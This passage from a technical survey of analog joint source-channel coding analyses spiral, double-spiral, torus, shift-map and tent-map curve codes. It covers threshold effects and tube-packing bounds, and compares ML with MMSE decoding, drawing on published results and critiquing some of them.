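| 0.020 | 28.0 dB | 31.0 dB | 41.1 dB | 47.0 dB |
| 0.025 | 26.0 dB | 29.0 dB | 39.2 dB | 41.5 dB |
| 0.030 | 24.4 dB | 27.5 dB | 37.6 dB | 32.3 dB |
| 0.040 | 21.9 dB | 25.0 dB | 35.1 dB | 21.0 dB |
| 0.050 | 20.0 dB | 23.0 dB | 32.3 dB | 15.4 dB |
| 0.060 | 18.4 dB | 21.5 dB | 26.9 dB | 12.2 dB |
| 0.080 | 15.9 dB | 19.0 dB | 16.8 dB | 8.7 dB |
| 0.100 | 14.0 dB | 17.1 dB | 11.4 dB | 7.0 dB |

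At an SNR of 28 dB, the tighter spiral has the 6 dB advantage expected from doubling the length. That advantage is gone once the SNR drops to 24 dB, and the tighter spiral falls below repetition at about 23 dB. The wider spiral stays ahead of repetition down to about 17 dB. The last few entries in the right-hand column are the least accurate, because jumps across two folds are no longer negligible there.

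One way to locate the threshold is to find where the anomalous error overtakes the weak-noise error. This happens at about 19 dB for $\Delta = 0.4$ and 26 dB for $\Delta = 0.2$, so halving the spacing raises the threshold by 7 dB. A fixed ratio of $\Delta$ to $\sigma$ at the threshold would give a 6 dB increase, but the tighter spiral has a smaller weak-noise error, so rarer jumps are enough to overtake it. At the threshold, the folds are $7.1\sigma$ apart on the wider spiral and $8.1\sigma$ apart on the tighter one.

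For a known noise level, the best spacing minimises the sum of the two errors. At $\sigma = 0.05$ it is about 0.41, or $8.2\sigma$, so the spiral in the worked example is close to the best one for an SNR of 20 dB. Its SDR of 32.3 dB is still 8 to 9 dB below the OPTA of a uniform source. According to the weak-noise formula alone, a spiral would need folds about $3\sigma$ apart to reach OPTA, but at that spacing noise would carry a point across a given midline about 7% of the time. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from keeping the folds far enough apart to make jumps rare.

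The order in which a curve visits its folds also matters, but it has only a small effect on the threshold. A jump on the spiral skips a whole turn, whereas on a curve that runs back and forth in parallel lines, like Shannon's winding line in a square, a jump near a bend lands on a source value close to the right one. For a square with the same area as the disc and the same fold spacing, the mean squared jump is smaller by a factor of about 4.7, ignoring the ends of both curves, but the square needs 5% more power. Because $Q$ is so steep, this 4.7-fold reduction lets the code tolerate less than 1 dB of extra noise. For the same reason, an estimate of the anomalous error can be off by a factor of two or three and still give nearly the right threshold.

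### The double spiral

A spiral with one arm suits a source that runs from one end of an interval to the other. A Gaussian source has its most common values around zero and spreads equally to both sides, and a code saves power by sending those common values near the origin. The usual design has two arms that start at the origin, one for positive and one for negative values. Abou Saleh writes it as

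$$\mathbf{s}(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\Delta}{\pi}\,\varphi\,(\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi), \qquad \varphi = \sqrt{\frac{6.25\,|x|}{\Delta}} ,$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative $x$. Each arm moves outwards by $2\Delta$ per turn, and the other arm runs midway between its turns, so neighbouring arms are $\Delta$ apart. The constant 6.25 is close to $2\pi$. It makes the distance from the origin along the arm almost equal to $|x|$, which gives the curve a nearly constant speed of 1. The transmitter then multiplies $x$ by a gain $\alpha$, chosen to use up the power budget, before applying the map.

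Khina, Pettersson and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Rate Control over AWGN Channels via Analog Joint Source–Channel Coding*, use the same shape and call it a bi-spiral. They note that the sign has to multiply both coordinates. If it multiplied only the first, the negative arm would mirror the positive one and cross it repeatedly, and no decoder could tell apart the two values at a crossing.

The neighbouring arm always carries the opposite sign, so a jump turns a large positive value into a large negative one. If the spacing is small, the decoder returns roughly $-x$ and the error is about $2|x|$. With a neighbour on each side, the anomalous error for a Gaussian source is approximately

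$$D_{\text{anom}} \approx 8\,\sigma_x^2\,Q\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

the leading part of Abou Saleh's longer expression. The cost of a jump does not shrink when the arms are closer together, as it does on the single spiral. For a uniform source of unit range in a disc of radius 1, the mean squared jump to one neighbour is about $1/3$ on the double spiral and $2\Delta^2$ on the single one. The two are nearly equal at $\Delta = 0.4$, but at $\Delta = 0.1$ a jump on the double spiral costs about 17 times as much. The second arm is worthwhile for sources that concentrate around zero. A uniform source gains nothing from it, because both spirals fill the disc evenly and need the same power.

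Abou Saleh simulated the double spiral for a Gaussian source. At each SNR, he chose the spacing that minimised the sum of the calculated weak-noise and anomalous errors. With an ML decoder, the calculated and simulated errors agree at moderate and high SNRs but not at low ones. He attributes part of the mismatch to the region around the origin, where the arms are not evenly spaced. A spiral designed for strong noise has wide spacing and few turns, so a larger share of source values maps to that region.

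Abou Saleh, Alajaji and Chan, in *Hybrid Digital-Analog Source-Channel Coding with One-to-Three Bandwidth Expansion*, report results for a source uniform on $[-1,1]$, at SNRs from 0 to 25 dB. The double spiral stays within 8 dB of the OPTA of a Gaussian source, much as it does when the source is Gaussian. The uniform source's own limit can be up to 1.5 dB higher than this reference. The single spiral of the worked example is 7.8 dB below the same reference, so it performs about equally well.

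Their printed formula for the anomalous error of a source uniform on $[-a,a]$ also omits the source density $1/(2a)$, so the result has the dimensions of $a^3$ instead of $a^2$ and is twice too large on $[-1,1]$. Like the other factors of this size, this one changes the threshold by only a few tenths of a decibel.

Below about 10 dB, a decoder that takes the source distribution into account does much better on the double spiral than the ML decoder. Khina and colleagues find that with ML decoding, the spiral offers no improvement over repetition below 5 dB. They also find that a radius proportional to $\sqrt{|x|}$, as in Abou Saleh's formula, is better at high SNRs, while a radius proportional to $|x|$, which makes the speed along the arms increase outwards, is better at low SNRs.

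Khina and colleagues needed the code to control an unstable system over a noisy link, where the source number is the correction to the controller's estimate of the system's state. Their stability guarantee requires the mean squared error to stay below a fixed level for every value sent, not just on average. The ordinary double spiral fails this requirement because the error from a jump grows with $|x|$. They therefore make the radius grow slightly faster with the angle, so that the spacing widens outwards and jumps become rarer where they would cause larger errors. This changes the average SDR only slightly.

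### Two source numbers in one channel use

Dimension reduction uses the same curves without the risk of jumps at the receiver. In the 2:1 case, the transmitter sends a pair of numbers in one channel use. It finds the point nearest to the pair on a spiral in the source plane and sends that point's position along the spiral as a single real value. The receiver gets a noisy version of the position and returns the corresponding point on the spiral. Abou Saleh traces the idea to Shannon, who suggested reading his drawing of the winding line with the source and channel spaces exchanged.

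The folds are still only $\Delta$ apart, but the noise now acts along the curve instead of across it, so it would have to move the reading a whole turn to reach the neighbouring fold. As long as the curve is continuous, a little more noise moves the reading a little further, and Floor and Ramstad conclude that no anomalous errors occur.

The abrupt change happens at the transmitter, before any noise enters. Two almost identical pairs on opposite sides of a midline map to very different channel values. This does no harm, because each value represents a point within about $\Delta/2$ of its pair.

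The error has two parts. Replacing the pair with the nearest point on the spiral adds a mean squared error of $\Delta^2/12$, the same as rounding to steps of size $\Delta$. Channel noise adds a displacement along the curve proportional to the curve's speed, so stretching now amplifies the noise instead of suppressing it. A tighter spiral lowers the first part and raises the second.

With the $\Delta = 0.4$ spiral, the total error grows gradually as the channel noise increases. Suppose the pairs are uniform over the disc of radius 1, so the channel values are nearly uniform over their range. At 20 dB, the approximation contributes $0.16/12 = 0.013$ to the mean squared error of the pair, and the channel noise contributes $L^2/(12\cdot\mathrm{SNR}) = 0.051$. Quadrupling the noise power raises the noise contribution to at most 0.206, so the total error grows by a factor of at most 3.4, compared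 with 125 when the same spiral carries one number over two channel uses.

The words "at most" are needed because the straight-line distance between two points on a curve is never longer than the path along it, so bending reduces the effect of the noise. Floor and Ramstad's second-order formula has a curvature term with the opposite sign because their expansion leaves out a third-order term of the curve that contributes at the same order in the noise. Including it changes their $+\tfrac34$ to $-\tfrac14$ for a curve of constant speed.

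Simulations in an earlier version of Floor and Ramstad's paper show the two kinds of behaviour by comparing a 2:3 code, which combines a quantizer with a linear map, and a 2:1 spiral. When the noise was weaker than each code was designed for, the 2:3 code improved at the same rate as a linear code, and the spiral's remaining error came mainly from the approximation. When the noise was stronger, anomalous errors dominated in the 2:3 code, and its performance moved away from OPTA faster than it had under weak noise, while the spiral's error came mainly from displacement along the curve.

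The curve must be continuous to avoid anomalous errors. If the transmitter uses separate line segments instead, a small change in the channel value can move the reading from the end of one segment to the start of another far away.

A 2:1 code also comes closer to its limit than a 1:2 code. Abou Saleh describes a numerical method that optimises a finite set of points without assuming any curve. In the 2:1 case, with 512 points and a Gaussian source, the points fall along a straight line at an SNR of 0 dB and along something like a double spiral at 20 dB. Such codes come within about 1 dB of OPTA, while the 1:2 spirals can fall up to 8 dB short. Much of the difference is probably due to spacing, since a 2:1 code does not need a safety margin of $8\sigma$ between its folds.

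## How long a curve fits: tube packing and families of curves

In the plane, the area formula $L \approx \pi R^2/\Delta$ relates a curve's length to its fold spacing. With more than two channel uses per source number, a volume replaces the area, and the length grows faster as the folds move closer together.

### The tube

We surround the curve with a tube of radius $\rho$. From here on, $\rho$ means this radius, not the radius of curvature. The tube's cross-section at each point is an $(N-1)$-dimensional ball perpendicular to the curve. If the tube never overlaps itself, neighbouring folds are at least $2\rho$ apart, and perpendicular noise shorter than $\rho$ cannot cause a jump.

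The volume of the tube is its length times the volume of its cross-section. Bends make no difference, because the outer side of a bend gains what the inner side loses. Let $V_n$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. If the power budget keeps the curve within a distance $R$ of the origin, the tube has to fit into a ball of radius $R+\rho$, so

$$L \;\le\; \frac{V_N\,(R+\rho)^N}{V_{N-1}\,\rho^{N-1}} .$$

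When $\rho$ is small compared with $R$, the curve's length is at most of order $R^N/\rho^{N-1}$. With $N=2$ and $\Delta = 2\rho$, this reduces to the area formula. Halving the tube's radius doubles the possible length in the plane and multiplies it by eight with four channel uses.

A curve that fills the ball evenly has a mean squared distance from the origin of $NR^2/(N+2)$, so the power budget allows $R^2 = (N+2)P$. Write $c = \rho/\sigma$ for the radius of the tube in units of the noise. For a uniform source, the weak-noise error $\sigma^2/L^2$ then gives

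$$\mathrm{SDR}_{\text{weak}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{(N+2)^N}{12}\left(\frac{V_N}{V_{N-1}}\right)^{2}\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^N}{c^{\,2(N-1)}} .$$

If $c$ is constant, the error falls as $\sigma^{2N}$, so each decibel of SNR adds $N$ decibels of SDR. OPTA has the same slope at high SNR. This slope applies to a series of curves, each built for its own noise level. But a single curve gains only 1 dB of SDR per decibel of SNR once the noise is weak.

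The factor in front of $\mathrm{SNR}^N$ is less favourable. With $c=4$, as on the spiral of the worked example, it is 0.21 for $N=2$, 0.072 for $N=3$ and 0.037 for $N=4$, while OPTA for a uniform source has a factor of 1.42 at every $N$. The shortfall is therefore about 8, 13 and 16 dB. Gaps between the tubes add to it when $N$ is larger than 2. Parallel round tubes fill at most 91% of three-dimensional space, which adds 0.8 dB. In four dimensions the cross-sections of the tubes are balls, and the densest known arrangement of balls fills 74% of space, which adds 2.6 dB.

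### Why the tube has to widen relative to the noise

Keeping $c$ constant as the SNR rises does not work at a fixed $N$, because the probability of a jump, $Q(c)$, stays the same. On the single spiral, the squared source distance covered by a jump shrinks in proportion to $\Delta^2$, so the anomalous error falls only as $\sigma^2$. The weak-noise error falls as $\sigma^4$, so jumps eventually dominate the total error.

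Minimising the sum of the two errors at each SNR shows how the best spacing changes:

| SNR | Best fold spacing | SDR of the spiral | Shortfall from the uniform source's OPTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | $8.2\sigma$ | 32.3 dB | 9.3 dB |
| 40 dB | $10.6\sigma$ | 70.3 dB | 11.2 dB |
| 60 dB | $12.3\sigma$ | 109.1 dB | 12.4 dB |

At 40 dB, a spiral that kept the old spacing of $8.2\sigma$ would reach only 58 dB.

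The same reasoning gives the rate of widening for any $N$. The jump probability falls roughly as $e^{-c^2/2}$, and it has to keep pace with a power of the SNR, so $c^2$ has to grow in proportion to $\ln \mathrm{SNR}$. The weak-noise error contains the factor $c^{2(N-1)}$. The best SDR therefore grows as

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^N}{(\ln \mathrm{SNR})^{N-1}} .$$

Kleiner and Rimoldi (2009), in *Asymptotically Optimal Joint Source-Channel Coding with Minimal Delay*, proved that a simple code achieves this. Their transmitter rounds the source number to a multiple of $1/\beta$, sends the rounded value in the first channel use, and multiplies the rounding error by $\beta$. It repeats these steps on each magnified error, but sends the last one without rounding. With $\beta = 10$ and three channel uses, the source value 0.3742 becomes 0.4, then $-0.3$, then 0.42, and the receiver computes $0.4 - 0.03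 + 0.0042$. The code repeatedly applies the remainder scheme from the rough calculation for two channel uses.

A larger $\beta$ magnifies the last remainder more but puts the rounded values closer together. Setting $\beta^2 = k\,\mathrm{SNR}/(N\ln\mathrm{SNR})$, where $k$ is a constant, gives the rate above. The distance between neighbouring rounded values, in units of the noise, then grows as $\sqrt{\ln\mathrm{SNR}}$, the same rate at which the tube must grow.

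Kleiner and Rimoldi call the scheme asymptotically optimal because the ratio of $\log\mathrm{SDR}$ to $\log\mathrm{SNR}$ tends to $N$, the highest value possible. That is a weaker property than it sounds. As they point out themselves, the gap to OPTA in decibels grows without limit. From 20 to 40 dB, $\ln\mathrm{SNR}$ doubles, so the formula predicts an extra loss of about 3 dB at $N=2$ and 9 dB at $N=4$. (The spiral in the table loses 2 dB, because 20 dB is still far from the limiting regime.)

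A second paper by Kleiner and Rimoldi (2010), *A Tight Bound on the Performance of a Minimal-Delay Joint Source-Channel Coding*, showed that neither a better decoder nor a better choice of $\beta$ removes the logarithmic factor from this scheme. The proof uses an idea of Jacob Ziv's. Take two source values a distance $\delta$ apart whose channel points are a distance $d$ apart. Any decoder that estimates the source value can also be used to decide which of the two was sent, and no decoder can do that with an error probability below $Q(d/2\sigma)$. Each wrong decision means an error of at least $\delta/2$ in the source value. This argument gives a lower bound on the weak-noise error when the two values lie within one rounding interval, and a lower bound on the probability of large errors when they are exactly $1/\beta$ apart and so differ only in the first channel use. No choice of $\beta$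 makes both bounds small enough to remove the logarithmic factor.

The result covers only this family of encoders. According to the 2010 paper, it was still an open question whether any other code that sends one number at a time could do better. But Kleiner and Rimoldi credit Ingber and colleagues with a 2008 proof that such codes perform strictly worse than codes with unlimited delay whenever $N > 1$. That proof settles part of the question about OPTA on which Floor and Ramstad gave only an impression.

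### Many source numbers at once

The safety margin shrinks when a code handles many source numbers together. Floor and Ramstad take the tube argument from a textbook treatment of 1:N codes and extend it to $M$ source numbers in $N$ channel uses. The source now occupies an $M$-dimensional surface, and the cross-section of the "tube" has the remaining $N-M$ dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the length of a noise vector varies less relative to its typical value, so the tube need only be slightly wider than the typical perpendicular noise.

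Suppose that a code has twice as many channel uses as source numbers and that the perpendicular noise leaves the tube in about 6 cases out of 100,000. With one source number, the tube has to be 4 times as wide as the root-mean-square perpendicular noise, which lowers the weak-noise SDR by 12 dB compared with a tube that has no margin. With 100 source numbers, the factor is 1.28 and the loss is 2.1 dB. With 10,000, the factor is 1.03 and the loss is 0.2 dB.

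Floor and Ramstad's Proposition 3 applies to surfaces that stretch the source equally in all directions, are nearly flat over distances comparable with the noise, keep their folds a full tube's width apart everywhere, and fill the channel space as densely as these conditions allow. For a Gaussian source, as $M$ and $N$ grow without bound at a fixed ratio $N/M$, the anomalous error of any such surface vanishes and its weak-noise error approaches OPTA.

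The proposition does not show that any such surface exists. Floor and Ramstad compare volumes because they consider it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to prove in general that suitable parametric surfaces exist. In the plane, a set of separate parallel segments meets the conditions, and a spiral probably does when the noise is weak, but they do not settle whether either has a counterpart in many dimensions. They expect the result to hold mainly at high SNR. Digital codes show that OPTA is attainable with long blocks, but it is not known whether a smoothly stretched surface can attain it too.

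### Curves that wind around a torus

The volume bound gives no recipe for a curve. In more than two dimensions the best-studied recipe uses pairs of coordinates, each pair tracing a circle at its own rate:

$$\mathbf{s}(x) = (r_1\cos\omega_1x,\; r_1\sin\omega_1x,\; r_2\cos\omega_2x,\; r_2\sin\omega_2x,\;\dots)$$

Vaishampayan and Costa (2003), in *Curves on a sphere, shift-map dynamics, and error control for continuous alphabet*, obtain such curves from the equation $\dot{\mathbf{s}} = A\mathbf{s}$, where $A$ is a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The velocity is then always perpendicular to the position, so the point stays on a sphere and every source value takes the same power. Moving along the curve is equivalent to rotating the whole space, so the curve looks the same from each of its points, with a constant speed of $\sqrt{\sum r_i^2\omega_i^2}$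 and the same distance to the nearest fold everywhere. The spiral, by contrast, has an irregular centre and an outer edge.

With four channel uses, the curve lies on the product of two circles, called a flat torus because it unrolls without distortion into a rectangle with sides $2\pi r_1$ and $2\pi r_2$. On the rectangle, the curve is a straight line that leaves at one edge and re-enters at the opposite one, so it appears as a set of parallel stripes. If the line goes $u_1$ times around the first circle and $u_2$ times around the second, its length is $2\pi\sqrt{u_1^2r_1^2+u_2^2r_2^2}$. The distance between stripes is the area of the rectangle divided by that length.

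*Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes* illustrates this with a curve of type (4, 5). If both circles have radius $1/\sqrt2$, which makes the power per channel use $1/4$, the curve is 28.4 long and its stripes are about 0.69 apart along the surface. A straight line with the same average power is only 3.46 long, so the torus curve has an 18 dB advantage when the noise is weak.

However, a torus made of $N/2$ circles has only $N/2$ dimensions, so the curve leaves the rest of the channel space empty. The curve's length is at most proportional to $1/\rho^{N/2-1}$, so with $\rho$ proportional to $\sigma$ the SDR grows as $\mathrm{SNR}^{N/2}$, with half the slope of OPTA. *Curves on a sphere* (Vaishampayan and Costa, 2002) reports that the error decays at about this rate.

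*Curves on Flat Tori* recovers some of the lost space by using several tori. Tori with different radii $(r_1, r_2, \dots)$ lie on the same sphere, and the distance between two of them equals the distance between their lists of radii. The designer chooses lists that are at least $2\rho$ apart, winds a curve around each torus, and divides the source interval among the curves in proportion to their lengths. With a single torus and equal radii, the scheme reduces to Vaishampayan and Costa's.

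The gain is considerable even in four dimensions. The table compares curves with the same average power, $P=1/4$, and the same tube radius, 0.1. The last row gives the volume bound, assuming the cross-sections are packed as densely as balls can be.

| Curve, four channel uses | Length | Weak-noise gain over the line | Slope if $\rho$ is proportional to $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (repetition) | 3.5 | 0 dB | 1 |
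| One torus | about 99 | 29 dB | 2 |
| Seven tori on one sphere | about 490 | 43 dB | 3 |
| Whole ball (bound) | about 2,000 | 55 dB | 4 |

The slope of 3 requires the number of tori to grow as the tube gets thinner. A fixed number of tori improves the SDR by a constant but leaves the slope at 2. Even a code that covers the whole sphere has a slope one less than OPTA's, because it leaves the interior of the ball unused, as does the line in Shannon's first drawing.

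The two ends of a closed curve meet, so a little noise near $x=0$ can make the decoder return a value near 1. If the curve used the full loop, these mistakes alone would produce a mean squared error of about $0.8\,\sigma/L$, far more than $\sigma^2/L^2$. The transmitter therefore has to leave a short stretch of the loop unused, about as long as the safe distance between folds.

*Curves on Flat Tori* also covers the case of more than two circles, where the cross-section of the stripes is a lattice, or regular pattern of points, in $N/2-1$ dimensions. It shows that suitable whole-number windings bring this lattice as close as desired to the densest one, so the curve on each torus can approach the length limit for that torus.

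### Shifting digits

Vaishampayan and Costa's second code computes each channel value from the one before. Starting with the source value, the transmitter multiplies by a whole number $b$ and keeps only the part after the decimal point:

$$s_{n} = b\,s_{n-1} \bmod 1 .$$

With $b=10$, each step drops the leading decimal digit and moves the others one place to the left. If the source value is 0.3742, the transmitter sends 0.3742 and then 0.742. (It also centres and scales the values to suit the power budget.) Suppose noise changes these to 0.3942 and 0.732. The second value suggests that the source was 0.2732, 0.3732, 0.4732 or another number with the same later digits, and the receiver selects 0.3732 because it is closest to the first value. The error is 0.001, a twentieth of the error from the first channel use alone. If the noise had instead raised the first value by 0.06, to 0.4342, the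 receiver would have selected 0.4732, with an error of about 0.1.

With two channel uses, this code's curve consists of $b$ steep parallel segments in a square. For a unit square, the total length is $\sqrt{1+b^2}$ and the distance between neighbouring segments is $1/\sqrt{1+b^2}$, so length times spacing equals the area, consistent with the tube argument. The segments fill both dimensions of the square, which explains why the shift map can have the full slope. Kleiner and Rimoldi report that Vaishampayan and Costa proved a slope of $N-\epsilon$ for any small positive $\epsilon$, if $b$ grows suitably with the SNR. Kleiner and Rimoldi also describe the shift map as virtually the same as their own scheme, up to a rotation and a different use of the power budget.

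Chen and Wornell (1998), in *Analog Error-Correcting Codes Based on Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, arrived at such codes from chaos theory. They take the source value as the starting state of a chaotic system and transmit the successive states. In such a system, nearby starting points move apart exponentially fast while the state stays within fixed limits. A curve code needs both properties, since the first stretches the source and the second limits the power.

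One of their maps doubles the state and drops the whole part, which shifts the binary digits by one place. The other is the tent map,

$$f(z) = 1 - |2z-1| ,$$

which also doubles distances but folds the upper half of the interval back instead of cutting it off. The transmitted points then form a continuous zigzag, without the breaks of the shift map. Chen and Wornell build their code on the tent map, for which a fast ML decoder exists. They interpret it as a coarse digital signal for the most significant bit with finer information added on top.

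In both theory and simulations, the error of the tent-map code falls exponentially as channel uses are added, but only down to a floor that depends on the SNR. The floor exists because $x$ and $1-x$ have the same second state, and therefore the same later states, so only the first channel use distinguishes them. When $x$ is near $\tfrac12$, the two values are so close that even weak noise in the first channel use can make the decoder confuse them, and later channel uses cannot correct the mistake. Each of these mistakes causes only a small error, but averaging over the source and including the corresponding mistakes at later steps gives a maximum SDR of about $1.3\,\mathrm{SNR}^{3/2}$, however many channel uses there are.

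Repetition has no such ceiling. Its SDR is $1+N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$, which overtakes the tent-map code's at roughly $N = 1.3\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$, or 13 channel uses at 20 dB. In Chen and Wornell's experiments, too, the tent map does better at high SNR or with few channel uses, and repetition does better otherwise. The digit-dropping map avoids this confusion because two source values with the same second state always lie half the range apart. But its multiplier is fixed at 2, so each extra channel use adds at most 6 dB of SDR, however high the SNR is.

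### Tubes for strong noise

Most of these designs aim at high SNR. *Constant Curvature Curve Tube Codes for Low-Latency Analog Error Correction* (Buvarp, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents curves designed for very noisy channels. It uses the torus formula with the lowest possible rates, $\omega_i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and adjusts only the radii. For an odd number of channel uses, it adds a last coordinate proportional to $x$, which turns the curve into a kind of helix.

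Their measure of thickness comes from knot theory. Any three points on a curve determine a circle, and the smallest such circle gives the radius of the thickest tube that the curve can carry. It accounts for both dangers at once. Three points close together on a sharp bend give a small circle, and so do points on two folds that nearly touch. A numerical search then chooses the radii that maximise the share of the surrounding ball which the tube fills:

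$$\text{density} = \frac{L\,V_{N-1}\,\rho^{N-1}}{V_N\,(1+\rho)^N} .$$

The best density Buvarp and colleagues found is 0.38 with four channel uses, 0.11 with six and 0.007 with ten. They did not always use the best available rates. With six channel uses, they kept rates of 1, 2 and 3, which gave a density of 0.112, although rates of 1, 3 and 5 gave 0.122.

The resulting curves are short and thick. With ten channel uses and a total power of 1, the published radii give a length of about 20 and a tube radius of 0.74. Repetition uses a line 3.5 long at the same power. The tube code therefore gains about 14 dB over repetition when the noise is weak, if it uses nine tenths of the loop as Buvarp and colleagues do.

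The paper's headline claim concerns the opposite regime. It states that the codes come within 5 dB of OPTA at SNRs below $-5$ dB, for up to ten channel uses. At such SNRs OPTA is itself low, and repetition is already close to it. These are the values at exactly $-5$ dB:

| Channel uses | Repetition | Gaussian OPTA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 dB | 2.4 dB | 0.3 dB |
| 4 | 3.6 dB | 4.8 dB | 1.2 dB |
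| 6 | 4.6 dB | 7.2 dB | 2.5 dB |
| 8 | 5.5 dB | 9.5 dB | 4.1 dB |
| 10 | 6.2 dB | 11.9 dB | 5.7 dB |

Repetition thus meets the 5 dB standard with up to eight channel uses. With ten, it falls 0.7 dB short at $-5$ dB but meets the standard at about $-5.5$ dB and below. The claim is therefore very weak evidence for the curve. In the paper's experiments, repetition with a suitable linear decoder gave the best results below 0 dB with two, four, six and eight channel uses. Buvarp and colleagues plot no SDR results for ten channel uses, the only case in which the tube code would have to beat repetition for the claim to be true.

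The curve probably does not help there because the noise is too large relative to the tube. With ten channel uses at $-5$ dB, the typical perpendicular noise is 1.7, more than twice the tube's radius, so the receiver usually cannot determine which part of the curve the transmitter used. The codes become useful at higher SNRs, and their plots of SDR against SNR bend at around 5 to 10 dB.

Some of the reported gains at those SNRs also look too high. In a comparison with digital codes, the paper reports an SDR of 30 dB at an SNR of 8.4 dB for the code with six channel uses. The weak-noise formula, applied to the published radii and rates, gives 26.6 dB. The discrepancy may come from different definitions of the SNR. At 26.6 dB, the code is still 10 dB better than repetition but 27 dB below OPTA, because a curve this short uses little of the channel's capacity at that noise level.

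### Curves found by computer

All the families so far start from a formula. In *Optimal Mappings for Joint Source Channel Coding*, Akyol, Rose and Ramstad (2010) instead use an algorithm that adjusts the map point by point. A formula gives the best receiver for a given transmitter, which returns the average source value given the received signal. No formula gives the best transmitter for a given receiver, but one can calculate how a small change to each channel point would alter the error and the power. The algorithm moves the points slightly in the direction that lowers a weighted sum of error and power, updates the receiver, and repeats until the sum stops falling.

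The search can get stuck at a map that no small change improves, even though a quite different map would do better. To avoid poor solutions of this kind, Akyol and colleagues started from spirals. For a Gaussian source, the optimised maps beat the spiral throughout the ranges tested, both with two source numbers in one channel use (2:1) and with one source number in two channel uses. They also beat a spiral with only its receiver optimised, although optimising the receiver alone already brought a significant gain in the 2:1 case.

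The optimised 2:1 map still resembles a spiral. It differs mainly between the arms, where the transmitter no longer sends exactly the value of the nearest point on the curve. The search began with a spiral, so the resemblance is weaker evidence for that shape than the result of Abou Saleh's numerical method, which arrived at a similar shape without assuming a curve.

When one source number was sent in two channel uses, the optimised map remained much further from OPTA than in the 2:1 case. Akyol and colleagues suggested that either the limit for codes without delay is lower or the algorithm had stopped at a poor solution. Only the 1:2 code needs a safety margin between folds, which makes the first explanation more likely but does not rule out the second.

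Buvarp and colleagues used neural networks to search for better codes. They trained an autoencoder, in which one network acts as the transmitter and another as the receiver, with simulated channel noise between them. The transmitter was not restricted to curves of constant curvature, but in thousands of runs from random starting values, the networks never found a code better than the designed curve. When training started from the designed curve, the transmitter barely changed.

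These failures show that the designed curve is hard to beat with this kind of training, but not that it is the best. The networks could represent the designed curve itself, yet from random starting values they did not come close to its performance, so the training was evidently missing good solutions. Buvarp and colleagues also cite work by others in which autoencoders built from recurrent networks (networks that process their input step by step) matched or beat Archimedean spirals for Gaussian sources, especially at low SNR. At low SNR, straight lines do well and spirals do badly, so beating a spiral there does not require a longer or more densely packed curve.

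## Reading a noisy point back to a number

The SDRs of the worked spiral assume an ML decoder. If the received point lies just inside the midline between two folds, the decoder picks the nearer fold, even though the other was almost as likely. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) decoder uses both. It gives every source value a weight, the product of its prior density and its likelihood, and returns the weighted average:

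$$\hat{x}(\mathbf{y}) = E[x\mid\mathbf{y}] = \frac{\int x\,f(x)\,e^{-\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{s}(x)\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx}{\int f(x)\,e^{-\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{s}(x)\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx}.$$

No decoder has a lower mean squared error. For a given received point, the mean squared error of any estimate $g$ is

$$E[(x-g)^2\mid\mathbf{y}] = \operatorname{Var}(x\mid\mathbf{y}) + \big(g - E[x\mid\mathbf{y}]\big)^2 .$$

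The first term does not depend on $g$, and the second vanishes only when $g$ is the average.

### One fold or the average of two

Suppose a received point leaves two equally likely candidates, 0.2 on one fold and 0.8 on another. The ML decoder returns one of them. It is right half the time and wrong by 0.6 the other half, so its mean squared error is 0.18. The MMSE decoder returns their average, 0.5, which matches neither candidate. It is always wrong by 0.3, so its mean squared error is 0.09, half that of the ML decoder.

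As one candidate becomes more likely, the two decoders converge. If 0.2 has a probability of 90%, the MMSE decoder returns 0.26, and its mean squared error is 10% lower than that of ML. At 99%, it returns 0.206 and the reduction is 1%. The better decoder depends on how the reading is used. A controller penalized for squared error should average the candidates. A user who needs the value to within 0.01 should take the more likely candidate, because an average such as 0.5 matches neither.

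On the worked spiral, a transmitted value of 0.64 has one neighbour on another fold, at 0.16. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the ML decoder returns a value near 0.16 in 2.3% of transmissions. The MMSE decoder seldom does, but in about 7% of transmissions neither fold has a posterior probability above 90%, and it returns a value between 0.21 and 0.59. Its estimates average 0.624, against 0.629 for ML, so it is more biased despite its lower squared error. With $\sigma = 0.05$, these intermediate estimates occur only about once in 11,000 transmissions.

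Rescaling does not remove this bias. Khina and colleagues multiply the estimate by a constant so that its error is uncorrelated with the source, which suits their control scheme. For an MMSE decoder and a source with mean zero, the constant is $\mathrm{SDR}/(\mathrm{SDR}-1)$. This corrects the overall shrinkage towards the mean. But if the source mean is 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8 equals the mean, so rescaling around the mean does not change it.

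### How much averaging gains

For two parallel folds, the effect of averaging can be calculated exactly. It multiplies the anomalous error by 0.71 when the folds are $2\sigma$ apart, by 0.75 at $4\sigma$ and by 0.78 at $8\sigma$, and the factor approaches $\pi/4$ as the spacing grows. On the worked spiral at $\sigma = 0.1$, averaging raises the SDR from 11.4 to about 12.5 dB, still well below the 17.1 dB that repetition achieves. The threshold hardly moves because $Q$ is so steep that cutting the anomalous error by a quarter offsets about 0.5 dB of extra noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.1 dB at $\sigma = 0.05$.

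The MMSE decoder's advantage over ML is larger when the noise covers many folds. In the extreme case, the ML estimate is practically a random draw from the source's range, with a mean squared error of about $2\sigma_x^2$ for a uniform source. The MMSE decoder returns the source mean and has an error of $\sigma_x^2$, which is 3 dB better. The difference can be greater for a Gaussian source, because noise that pushes the received point far out along a spiral makes the ML decoder return values that the source almost never takes.

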